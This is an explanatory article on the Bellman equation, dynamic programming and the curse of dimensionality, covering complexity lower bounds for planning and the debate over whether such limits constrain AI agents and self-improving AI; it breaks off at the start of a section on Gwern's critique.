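# The curse of dimensionality and the limits of planning by value-maximising AI agents

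## The Bellman equation and how its cost grows with the number of variables

The Bellman equation gives the condition that a plan must meet to maximise an agent's long-run reward. The work of solving it exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world. Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who introduced the equation, called this growth the curse of dimensionality. It may limit what an AI agent can achieve, or it may only rule out exact solutions that no agent needs.

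Dynamic programming is the family of methods that rest on the Bellman equation. Its entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) lists the curse as an important limit on solving realistic large-scale problems. The entry also distinguishes situations where fast algorithms break the curse from situations where nothing can.

### States, policies and values

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes a physical system whose state at any time is a set of quantities called state variables. In current usage, a state contains everything about the present that affects what happens next, and a state variable is one number in its description. For a delivery van, the state variables might be its position, its fuel and the number of parcels still on board. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the immediate result) and moves to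 a new state, usually partly by chance. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of each next state define a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that once the agent knows the present state, knowing the past does not improve its predictions.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Comparing two policies requires weighing reward now against reward later, using a discount factor, γ. It lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 90 if it comes one step later and 81 if it comes two steps later. Rewards matter to the agent up to roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. This effective horizon is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. Economists usually treat the discount factor as a fact about somebody's preferences. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*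 that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from the rewards their actions bring, it is often just a setting to tune, because it also keeps infinite sums finite.

The value function gives, for each state, the expected total of discounted future reward under the best policy. The Bellman equation ties these values to one another:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \,\Big]$$

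The term r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Given V, an optimal policy is to take the action that attains this maximum in each state. The equation is based on Bellman's principle of optimality, which is quoted in several of the reviews in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy for the state that results from it.

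All of this assumes that the agent can see the state. A poker player cannot see the other hands, and a robot may not know which corridor it is in. A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent must infer from observations. The usual approach is to plan over beliefs instead of states, where a belief assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in. Bellman allowed for something like this in the preface to his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, which MacTutor reproduces. He remarks that one can take the components of the state to be definite quantities such as positions when in an optimistic mood, or probability distributions when in a pessimistic one.

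### Solving the equation by repeated sweeps

V appears on both sides of the equation, so computing the right-hand side requires already knowing V. Value iteration therefore starts with any guess at the values, such as zero for every state. It uses that guess in the right-hand side to compute a new value for every state, then repeats the process with the new values as the next guess. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.

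The guesses converge because each sweep shrinks the differences between them. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 in every state. For any one action, the expected next values also differ by at most 10, because averaging cannot increase the largest difference. Discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces this to at most 9. The value of the best action is the largest of several totals, and if none of the totals differs by more than 9, neither does the largest. If one of the guesses is the true value function, which a sweep leaves unchanged, then each sweep reduces the largest error in the other guess to at most γ times its previous size. RL Theory's lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* state that after k sweeps the largest error is at most γᵏ times the largest error at the start. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1965, as Rawat recounts, that the same argument works for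 very general sets of states and that the equation has exactly one bounded solution. He also proved that, with finitely many actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, not on the date or the history.

The problem of when to replace a machine that is either good or worn is small enough to solve by hand. It has the same structure as the two-state bus engine example used throughout Rawat's survey, but with different numbers. Let γ = 0.9. Keeping a good machine earns 10 this period, and the machine stays good with probability 0.8. Keeping a worn machine earns 4, and it stays worn. Replacing the machine costs 5 and provides a good one next period.

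Take the policy of keeping the machine when it is good and replacing it when it is worn, and write G and W for the values of the two states. Then

$$G = 10 + 0.9\,(0.8\,G + 0.2\,W), \qquad W = -5 + 0.9\,G$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives G = 9.1 + 0.882G, so G = 9.1/0.118, or about 77.1, and W is about 64.4. No other action does better against these values. Keeping the worn machine for one more period would give 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, less than 64.4. Replacing the good machine would give −5 + 0.9 × 77.1, or about 64.4, less than 77.1. The two values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, and since the equation has only one solution, the policy is optimal.

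An owner who never replaces the machine gets a value of 61.4 starting from a good machine and 40 starting from a worn one. A policy's optimality gap is how far its value falls below the best possible value, so never replacing has a gap of 15.7 from the good state and 24.4 from the worn state.

Value iteration reaches the same answer more slowly. From a guess of zero, the first sweep gives 10 for the good state and 4 for the worn one, and the second gives 17.9 and 7.6. In both, keeping the worn machine scores higher than replacing it, because the values do not yet include enough future reward to justify a new machine. On the third sweep, replacing it scores higher, by 11.1 to 10.8, and continues to do so from then on. Three sweeps are therefore enough to find the best policy, although the value for the good state is only 24.3, under a third of the true figure, because the owner needs only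 to rank the actions correctly to choose well. After ten sweeps the values are 51.8 and 39.1, and the γᵏ bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only after 85 sweeps.

### What each added variable costs

In one sweep, the algorithm takes every state, tries every action in it, and adds up the value of every state that might come next. RL Theory puts this at about S² × A operations for S states and A actions. For the machine, with two states and two actions, that is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 operations.

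The number of states, S, grows exponentially with the number of variables. If d variables describe the world and each can take n values, S is nᵈ, and a full sweep takes about n²ᵈ × A operations. For example, ten machines that share one repair budget have to be planned for together, which gives 2¹⁰ joint conditions and 2¹⁰ joint decisions. One sweep then takes about a billion operations. At a billion operations a second, that is about one second, but a sweep for twenty machines would take about 36 years.

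Rawat does this arithmetic for John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, which economists know well. The state is the engine's mileage on a grid of 175 points, and the choice each period is to keep the engine or replace it. The table gives Rawat's figures for one, three and five buses under a joint replacement decision. The figures for two and four buses come from applying the same formula.

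| Buses | States | Joint actions | Memory for the values | One sweep at 10⁹ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 2 | 1.4 kB | 61 microseconds |
| 2 | 30,625 | 4 | 245 kB | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 5.4 million | 8 | 43 MB | 3 days |
| 4 | 940 million | 16 | 7.5 GB | 450 years |
| 5 | 160 billion | 32 | 1.3 TB | 27 million years |

Each extra bus multiplies the time per sweep by 61,250, so faster hardware helps little. On a computer a billion times as fast, a single sweep would take about ten days for five buses and about 1,700 years for six, and a solution needs many sweeps.

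A large number of possible actions can slow the computation as much as a large number of states. In another of Rawat's examples, a shop stocks five products at 20 levels each. It has 3.2 million states, fewer than the three-bus fleet, but it can place 7,776 different joint orders, so one sweep takes 922 days, compared with three days for the fleet.

All these figures assume that any state can follow any other, so the sum over next states covers every state. This greatly overstates the computation needed for buses, because an odometer can't jump from any reading to any other within a month. A later section works out how much computation an algorithm saves by using this fact. In Rawat's own simulation of a wind farm with a battery, the exact method split each state variable into seven levels, which by the formula should multiply the computation by 49 for every added variable. But the program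 drew 20 random next states for each action instead of summing over all of them, and the measured time grew only 8.6-fold, from 37 seconds with three variables to 318 seconds with four. With five variables, it exceeded its ten-minute limit. Sampling the next state removed one of the two factors of nᵈ, but the other remained because the program still visited every state. The added variables therefore increased the running time even though they had no effect on the reward.

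Engineers still face this problem. *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), a paper on maintaining ageing infrastructure, observes that the numbers of states and actions both multiply with every added component, which rules out standard solvers for "even moderately sized systems". *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) needed exact optimal costs as a benchmark for algorithms that learn from data when to replace machines. It computed these costs for two machines with 13 possible ages each, which gives 169 joint states, whereas ten such machines would have about 138 billion.

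Planning is even harder when the state is hidden, because the agent has to plan over beliefs about the state, which have nearly as many dimensions as there are states. *Restricted Value Iteration* (2011) describes an agent finding its way through a very small maze with ten locations, which is trivial if the agent can see where it is. If it has to infer its location from what it observes, its belief is a list of ten probabilities, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. On computers that were slow by present standards, standard value iteration took 20,000 seconds to get within 0.01 of the optimal values, and a variant restricted to a small part of the belief space took 900.

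### What Bellman meant by the phrase

Rawat traces the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" to Bellman's 1957 book, but Ellis's university course notes, *The Curse of Dimensionality* (2024), quote it from the preface to a technical report dated 1956. There, Bellman uses the phrase for the various difficulties of problems whose solution is "quite definitely not routine when the number of variables is large".

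The classical way to plan a process of N stages was to treat the N decisions as variables in a single optimisation. Rawat repeats Bellman's calculation for ten stages with ten possible settings at each. Trying all 10¹⁰ combinations at one a second would take 2.77 million hours, or over 300 years. Dynamic programming instead works through the stages one at a time. It replaces one N-dimensional problem with N one-dimensional problems, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of stages. However, each of these smaller problems requires a value for every state. This is easy with one state variable, but the number of states, and therefore the computation, grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

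Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, rated the method extremely efficient for one state variable and feasible for two. With three variables at 100 values each, the table needed a million entries, more than any computer available to them could hold in fast memory. A million numbers now take up eight megabytes, and a server with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the table for five such variables. More than six decades of progress in hardware have therefore added about three variables.

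Bellman used the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for a practical obstacle to the methods he had, but it has since acquired a stricter meaning. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* reserves it for problems where the computation needed by even the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with the dimension. Proving this requires a worst-case lower bound, which shows that every algorithm needs at least a certain amount of work on some problem in a stated class. Numerical integration and global optimisation suffer from the curse in this sense, but convex optimisation, where any local optimum is also the global one, does not. Planning problems with continuous states also have lower bounds of this kind, and the argument that the curse limits every agent depends on them.

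### Exact and approximate planning

Bellman (1957), in *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, distinguished three senses in which people call a problem solved. They may have shown that a solution exists, have an algorithm that would find it, or have a feasible algorithm, one that reaches the desired accuracy "at a reasonable cost in time". He thought only the last was fully satisfying. His example was Cramer's rule, a textbook formula for the exact solution of a system of linear equations. For 100 equations it involves sums of 100! terms, a number with 158 digits, so anyone who wants an answer has to use an approximate method instead. By the same standard, value iteration solves the five-bus problem only in the second sense.

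Exact planning means solving the Bellman equation for every state, up to rounding error. Approximate planning means computing a good enough policy or value function without doing that. Value iteration blurs the distinction because it never quite reaches the true values, and RL Theory treats a run that stops after finitely many sweeps as an approximate method. Leaving out states saves far more computation than accepting less accurate values. At γ = 0.9, each further decimal digit takes about 22 more sweeps, while each further bus multiplies the computation in every sweep by 61,250. An owner of five buses who settled for rough values would still wait millions of years for the first ones.

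This idea is as old as the theory. Bellman's *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1953) presented several approximation techniques and singled out "approximation in strategy space", which means working directly on a guess at the policy instead of on the values. Six years later, Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead of a value for every point on a grid, and computing each value from the formula when the algorithm needed it. By their count, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 needs 10¹⁰ stored numbers for five variables. A polynomial of degree five needs 252, and one of degree ten needs 3,003. They described this as using computing time, which was expensive, to make up for memory that computers of the time did not have.

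Their method is an early case of function approximation, which represents the value function or the policy by a formula with few parameters instead of a table. It works only if a formula of that size can fit the true values, and counting the coefficients doesn't show whether it can. The paper's only test was on a problem with a single state variable, where the polynomial and the grid agreed to within about 0.01. This result was encouraging, but a problem with one variable can be solved on a grid without the polynomial.

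Arthur Samuel's checkers program, also from 1959, went further. Checkers has around 10²⁰ positions, and Rawat notes that the program scored them with a weighted sum of features, such as the advantage in pieces, which took only dozens of weights. The program learned those weights by playing against a copy of itself and adjusting them after each move, and it combined the scores with a search several moves ahead. It was a learned agent, an AI system whose policy comes from training, with or without search when it acts. Most of its successors use a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

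## The view that no agent can plan exactly, so every agent is limited

Samuel's checkers program chose its moves without solving the Bellman equation for checkers, which was far beyond the computers of its day. Some people hold that every agent is permanently in that situation. They argue that an agent is a computation, and that no feasible computation can find the best plan for a world with many variables, so every agent, human or artificial, must fall short of the best plan by an amount that matters. Mathematicians have proved much of what this argument assumes about computation. Its proponents have to defend separately the inference from the difficulty of computing the best plan to how well agents perform.

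### A lower bound for every algorithm

Value iteration is slow in many dimensions, but a faster method might exist. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, set a limit on how much faster a method could be, for a broad class of problems with continuous states. In this class, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state, and m such numbers describe the action. The aim is to minimise cost instead of maximising reward, which only changes the sign. Costs and transition probabilities must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that neither can change faster than a fixed rate K as the state or action changes.

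The algorithm has no formula for the world. It can submit a query that names a present state, an action and a next state, and it receives the immediate cost and the probability density of that transition. It may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. To count as correct, it must return a value within ε of the true one at every state, for every problem in the class. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved that on its worst problem any correct algorithm needs at least this many queries:

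$$c\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m} \text{ with mixing}, \qquad c\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m} \text{ without mixing}$$

Mixing means that some set of states has a positive chance of coming next whatever the current state and action, so the effects of the starting state soon fade. The constant c can differ between the two cases and depends on n, m and K, but not on ε or γ.

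The exponent is the number of dimensions in a query, and each operation in the Bellman equation contributes part of it. Approximating the value function means covering n dimensions of present states. At each state, finding the best action means searching m dimensions of actions, and computing the expected value of what follows means integrating over n dimensions of next states. If the agent has only a short list of possible actions, the m drops out of the exponent, as Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) point out in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, but the 2n remains.

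The table gives the formula's values for one action variable, costs between 0 and 1, an error of ε = 0.1, and c = 1.

| State variables | Mixing, γ = 0.9 | Mixing, γ = 0.99 | No mixing, γ = 0.9 | No mixing, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 10³⁵ |

At a billion queries a second, 10¹⁴ queries take about 28 hours and 10²¹ take about 32,000 years. These figures show how fast the work grows, not how much work a particular problem requires. The theorem holds only for small enough ε, and with one state variable, the constants in the printed proof guarantee nothing until the error is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 0.1. Chow and Tsitsiklis wanted to establish the rate of growth, and that result is firm. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of queries by at least 10,000 in every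 column.

A cleverer algorithm of the same kind could not do much better. *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) presents a method that starts with a coarse grid of states, uses the result as its first guess on a grid twice as fine, and repeats this until the grid is fine enough. With mixing, the method's total work stays within a constant factor of the lower bound. Accepting large errors in a few odd states does not help either, because the same bounds hold when only the average error has to be small. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add that the proof also covers algorithms that need to find the value of just one given state, such as the agent's current one.

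### How the proof works

The proof uses an imagined adversary who sees which queries the algorithm makes and then picks a problem on which the algorithm fails. In the simplest case, from the 1988 paper, there is one state variable and only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The cost in each period equals the state, and every next state is equally likely. Each query about transitions is then a point in a unit square, with the present state along one side and the next state along the other, and returns a density of 1.

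If the square is divided into small cells of width δ and the algorithm has queried only a small share of them, then for many present states there are many next states it has no information about. The adversary alters the probabilities only in the unqueried cells, raising them slightly for some low-cost next states and lowering them by the same total for high-cost ones. Because there is a limit on how fast the probabilities can change, each alteration is at most δ/2 in height.

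None of the algorithm's queries distinguishes the altered problem from the original, so it returns the same answer for both. But in the altered problem the next state is on average slightly better, by an amount proportional to δ. That gain recurs in every period and adds up over the agent's whole future to an amount proportional to δ/(1−γ). If the two true values differ by more than 2ε, no single answer can be within ε of both. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the algorithm must query a good share of cells so narrow that δ is about (1−γ)ε, and there are 1/δ² of those. With n state variables and m action variables, the square becomes a cube of 2n + m dimensions with 1/δ²ⁿ⁺ᵐ cells.

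Without mixing, the adversary has a stronger move. Chow and Tsitsiklis construct a problem with two regions that the agent can never leave. It incurs a cost of 1 per period in one region and no cost in the other. The adversary then adds a tiny chance of escaping from the costly region. If this chance is one in 10,000 per step, it lowers the total cost from 10 to about 9.99 at γ = 0.9, and from 100 to about 99.0 at γ = 0.99. The second reduction is roughly a hundred times as large because a patient agent has longer to escape and gains more once it has. This is why 1−γ is squared in the formula. An algorithm that plans for a patient agent has to look for very rare transitions, since any one of them could change the value of the whole region.

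### Problems with finitely many states

When there are finitely many states and actions, the theory classifies problems by how the running time grows with the length of the problem's description. The table shows the class of each of five kinds of planning.

| Planning problem | Class | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with every state listed | P-complete | Polynomial in the number of states, but probably hard to speed up greatly with many processors |
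| Two agents who cannot communicate | NP-complete | No polynomial algorithm known, and almost certainly none exists |
| POMDP with as many steps as states | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete; polynomial memory is enough, but known algorithms take exponential time |
| MDP described by its variables, long horizon | EXP-complete | Provably exponential |
| POMDP with an infinite horizon | Undecidable | No algorithm always gives the right answer |

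The first entry is for fully listed MDPs, which linear programming can solve in time polynomial in the length of the list. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the problem P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in P. But the list of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for a system that a few lines of text can describe, such as a fleet of machines.

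The problem is much harder when measured against the short description. Roughly n² numbers specify a network of n queues, but the network has at least 2ⁿ states, since each queue may be empty or not. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the problem of scheduling customers in such a network EXP-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some networks. Unlike the results for NP and PSPACE, this one does not depend on any unproved conjecture. If the horizon grows only polynomially with the description, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is still hard. One exception is the classic bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and only the chosen machine changes state. A fast exact method exists for this problem despite its enormous number of states. If the other machines can change too, the problem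 becomes at least as hard as any in PSPACE, even when nothing is random.

Hidden states make planning harder because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in the same 1987 paper that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps equals the number of states. Even if each observation narrows the state to three possibilities, exact planning remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. But in that case, an algorithm can get within any fixed error of the best value in polynomial time.

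Hidden state makes exact planning over an infinite horizon impossible in general. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every POMDP and every target value, whether some policy reaches the target. A program can still approximate the best value very closely when the agent discounts the future. At γ = 0.9, all rewards more than a hundred steps away are together worth less than 0.0003 of the largest possible reward in a single step, so the program can ignore them, though it must still do whatever computation the first hundred steps require. It cannot always decide whether the true value is exactly at the target or just below it.

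Planning can be hard even for two agents who each make a single decision, if they cannot communicate. Suppose each agent sees one of N signals and picks one of M actions without knowing what the other saw, and the loss depends on both signals and both actions. The task is to find the pair of rules for choosing actions based on signals that gives the lowest expected loss. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, note that this problem is NP-complete even when each agent has only three actions. Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans showed in 1985 that it remains hard in a special case from signal detection, where separate sensors must reach a joint decision.

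If each agent has ten possible signals and three actions, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, pairs of rules. With twenty signals there are about 10¹⁹. If the agents could tell each other what they saw, they would only have to find the best pair of actions for each pair of signals, which takes 900 comparisons with ten signals and 3,600 with twenty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that versions with continuous signals are hard. If certain standard conjectures hold, no algorithm can approximate the best rules in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so accepting a small error does not make the problem easy. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, doubts that the case without communication is realistic, because economic agents nearly always receive some information from one another, for instance through prices.

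### Limits set by physics

Exponential growth soon exceeds what any physical computer could handle. The board game Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Even if each of those operations had visited a different Go position, they would have covered at most about one position in every 10⁵⁰.

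Ordinary problems are this large too. A factory with 400 machines, each either good or worn, has more joint conditions than Lloyd's number of operations. The Chow and Tsitsiklis formula, in the first column of the earlier table, passes 10¹²⁰ at 30 state variables. Neither better hardware nor a longer wait can close gaps this large.

But the comparison with Go rules out only methods that visit every position. Good play does not require this, since Go programs beat the best human players after examining a tiny fraction of the positions.

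### From the theorems to agents

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued that the limits of computation shape how people and firms behave. In a 1996 passage that Rust quotes, Simon called optimisation in the real world impossible, with or without computers. He concluded that people and firms satisfice, meaning they accept an option that is good enough, "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". Some object that the gap between good enough and best is too small to matter, and Simon named Milton Friedman as the most vocal proponent of this objection. He answered that the gap matters a great deal. That answer depends on the size of the gap, which a lower bound on computing time does not measure.

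Rust put the inference in its boldest form in order to answer it. An actual economy has at least 100,000 different goods and services. If the work grows as (1/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of goods, then even a loose tolerance of 0.1 requires 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no plausible constant factor would make feasible. The bounds apply even to undiscovered algorithms, and to brains if a brain is a kind of computer. Rust thought experience supported the argument, since gifted researchers with supercomputers still had to work with toy models. He also noted that the programs of 1997 could barely recognise faces or understand speech, though today's programs can do both.

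In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that improves itself. He observed that most interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the system's size. If designing an intelligent system is equally hard, doubling the designer's ability would improve the result only by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage an improvement of only 19%, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

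The result depends on the assumption about how hard design is, which Naam offers as an analogy. It also depends on what the factor of 1.41 multiplies. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original post, in which 1.41 was a multiple of the human team's intelligence and the successor had only 70% of its designer's intelligence. In the revised post, 1.41 is a multiple of the AI's own intelligence. The post dates from early 2014, when the novelist William Hertling replied to it in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014). He compared the question to a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

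Naam made a point closer to the curse of dimensionality in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the writer George Dvorsky. He argued that for the hardest common class of problems, exponentially more computing power yields "something like linear progress". If each added variable doubles the work, a thousand times the computing power allows about ten more variables. In Rawat's bus fleet example, the same increase isn't enough to add even one bus.

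A January 2018 post from Princeton CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, supports this view with data on chess ratings. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The post concludes that designing better machines may well show similar diminishing returns. But the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the returns diminish therefore depends on whether ratings or odds matter to the agent.

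Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, used the theorems to argue that human work will not run out. He wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* in April 2018 that some mathematical problems will provably always be difficult or impossible for computers. He saw intelligence, too, as a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, so a machine that masters some of them leaves many others to people. His argument assumes that whatever is hard for computers is easier for people, but a lower bound that holds for every algorithm gives no reason to think so. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* reported in March 2025 that he nevertheless expected human-level AI to arrive after a few more "miracles". He described the missing ability as forming a new abstract concept and reasoning about it, not extra computing power.

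Gwern, who rejects the argument, breaks it into four steps. First, most tasks an agent faces are computationally hard. Second, hard tasks can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent will solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Third, slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards. Fourth, these slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run. The theorems in this section support only the first two steps, and only for exact or uniformly accurate solutions. The last two concern how performance turns into reward, which depends on the world the agent is in, and in a market or a war, for example, a slightly better plan may win everything.

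A more modest version of the view does not depend on those later links. An agent that cannot compute the best plan usually cannot tell how far its own plan falls short. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong, and that they have no general guarantee of reaching the best policy except in problems small enough to store in a table. The shortfall may be large or small, but the agent's designers may have no way to check.

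### What the theorems do not cover

All these bounds describe the worst problem in a class. As Rust explains, a wider class leaves more room for hard problems, and adding a single property that real problems share can change the result completely. He uses linear programming to show how misleading a worst case can be. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems that force the simplex method, the standard algorithm, through nearly every corner of the set of possible solutions, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On most practical problems, the simplex method visits very few corners and is often faster than methods with better worst-case guarantees. Rust concludes that whether an agent can solve a given problem is an empirical question, which depends on the hardware, the time available and the error it can tolerate.

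Chow and Tsitsiklis's bound also assumes that the algorithm learns about the world only by querying single points. An engineer who knows a robot arm's equations of motion has far more information than that. The proof applies to deterministic algorithms, and an algorithm that chooses some of its queries at random can avoid some of the computation.

The theorem also concerns values, whereas an agent acts on a policy, and in the machine replacement problem value iteration found the best policy long before its values were accurate. The 1989 paper argued in a short remark that finding a policy within ε of optimal must take at least as many queries as finding the values, because such a policy determines the true values to within ε. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew this argument in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, stating that it is not sufficient to establish the claim, which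 they still consider "most likely to be true".

The argument is flawed because finding an optimal policy can take far fewer queries than computing its value, as their own 1988 example shows. The agent in it has only one action, so it has only one policy, and that policy is optimal whatever the adversary does. Finding the policy takes no queries, but computing its value to within ε takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)ε)². When there are many actions, the adversary can alter the transitions for an action that the algorithm has hardly examined in a given state, as in the 1989 proofs, and an agent that never discovers this action may miss the improvement. The erratum suggests that similar constructions would yield a bound for policies, but does not prove this.

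## The view that approximate planning is enough

People who think approximate planning is enough accept that the lower bounds are mathematically correct but doubt that they limit agents much. They think an agent only needs to find good actions in the states it reaches, on the problems it faces.

### Rust's four ways round the bounds

Economists have faced this question about people, because their standard theory assumes that consumers and firms optimise. Rust treated feasibility as an empirical question, and admitted that logic alone cannot prove optimising possible, just as it cannot prove it impossible. The most convincing proof that it is possible would be hardware and software that solve a realistic problem. Even that would show only that agents could come close to the optimum. Whether they do is a separate empirical question.

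Rust listed four ways to get around the lower bounds: special structure, decomposition, randomisation and what he called knowledge capital. Each gives the algorithm an advantage it does not have in the proofs of those bounds.

Rust's example of special structure is a consumer who divides a budget among d goods. If the utility function is known only to have r continuous derivatives, the work grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/r). If it is known to be concave, the work grows only as d log(1/ε). For 100 goods, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives 10⁵⁰ and the second about 230, leaving constants aside. A concave function has no false peaks, so every uphill step leads towards the top, whereas the highest point of a merely smooth function could be almost anywhere. Rust did not try to settle whether people's utility functions are concave.

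Decomposition splits a large problem into small ones. Suppose a car rental firm must decide when to replace each of its N vehicles. If the rewards add up across vehicles, each vehicle wears independently, and no decision about one restricts the decisions about the others, then

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_N) = V_1(s_1) + \dots + V_N(s_N)$$

and the firm can solve N one-vehicle problems separately. The work then grows in proportion to N. Under these conditions, one sweep for each of the five buses in Rawat's example takes about 0.3 milliseconds in total, compared with 27 million years for a joint sweep. A shared repair budget would break the last condition, and few real problems separate perfectly. Rust thought people cope by treating their activities as nearly independent and replanning when a link turns up. Choosing what to read in the morning paper has nothing to do with choosing a route to work, unless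 the paper reports roadworks on the expressway.

Randomisation helps with the averaging in the Bellman equation. The average of N random draws has a typical error proportional to 1/√N, however many variables there are. However, the algorithm guarantees a small error only on average. Rust extended the idea to dynamic programming when the agent has a short list of actions and the transition probabilities are smooth enough. But, as he also noted, randomisation does not help with optimisation in the worst case, because a sample that estimates a function's average well can still miss a narrow peak.

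Rust's most striking evidence came from finance. Paskov and Traub (1995), in *Faster Valuation of Financial Derivatives*, valued a security backed by home mortgages and provided by Goldman Sachs. It paid out monthly for 30 years, so its expected value involved integrals over as many as 360 variables. A grid with only two points per variable would need about 10¹⁰⁸ evaluations, but Rust reports that 50,000 well-chosen points gave accurate answers. The points came from a fixed sequence that spreads them evenly. Every deterministic method of integration suffers from the curse in the worst case, but this one always beat random sampling in the tests, which surprised the Columbia University group that ran them.

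Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen, in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, attribute such successes to low effective dimension, meaning roughly that a few combinations of the 360 variables account for most of the variation. The mortgage security was therefore an easy problem in a hard class, and the lower bound for that class still holds. Valuing the security also involved no choice of actions, so the result is evidence about the averaging in the Bellman equation but not about the maximisation.

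Rust uses the term "knowledge capital" for the stock of solutions that an agent inherits. Computing the prices that balance supply and demand for d goods from scratch takes work that grows as (1/ε)ᵈ in the worst case. If yesterday's prices are close enough to today's, a standard method that starts from them needs work of the order of d³ log log(1/ε). With 1,000 goods and an error of 0.1, this cuts the work from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to roughly a billion. Rust extended the idea to institutions and to DNA, which spares animals from working out most of their behaviour. He added that evolution only requires a species to solve the problems it typically meets. A gazelle alone may be unable to outwit a cheetah, but most gazelles survive by running towards the middle of the herd. Inherited solutions lose their value when the world changes quickly, and Rust gave the dinosaurs as an example.

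Markets also show why success for a group is weak evidence about its members. In a double auction, buyers and sellers call out prices and trade when two of them agree. Finding the optimal strategy means solving a game that appears intractable. Yet Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found in 1993 that programs bidding at random, with the sole constraint that they never trade at a loss, captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Most of this success came from the rules of the market. An individual random bidder was still a poor trader, and Rust reports that many other strategies could easily exploit it.

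### Gwern's test of the argument about AI

Gwern makes a similar case about AI. He grants that it is coherent to argue from the difficulty of tasks to small long-term consequences, but he disputes every step of the argument.

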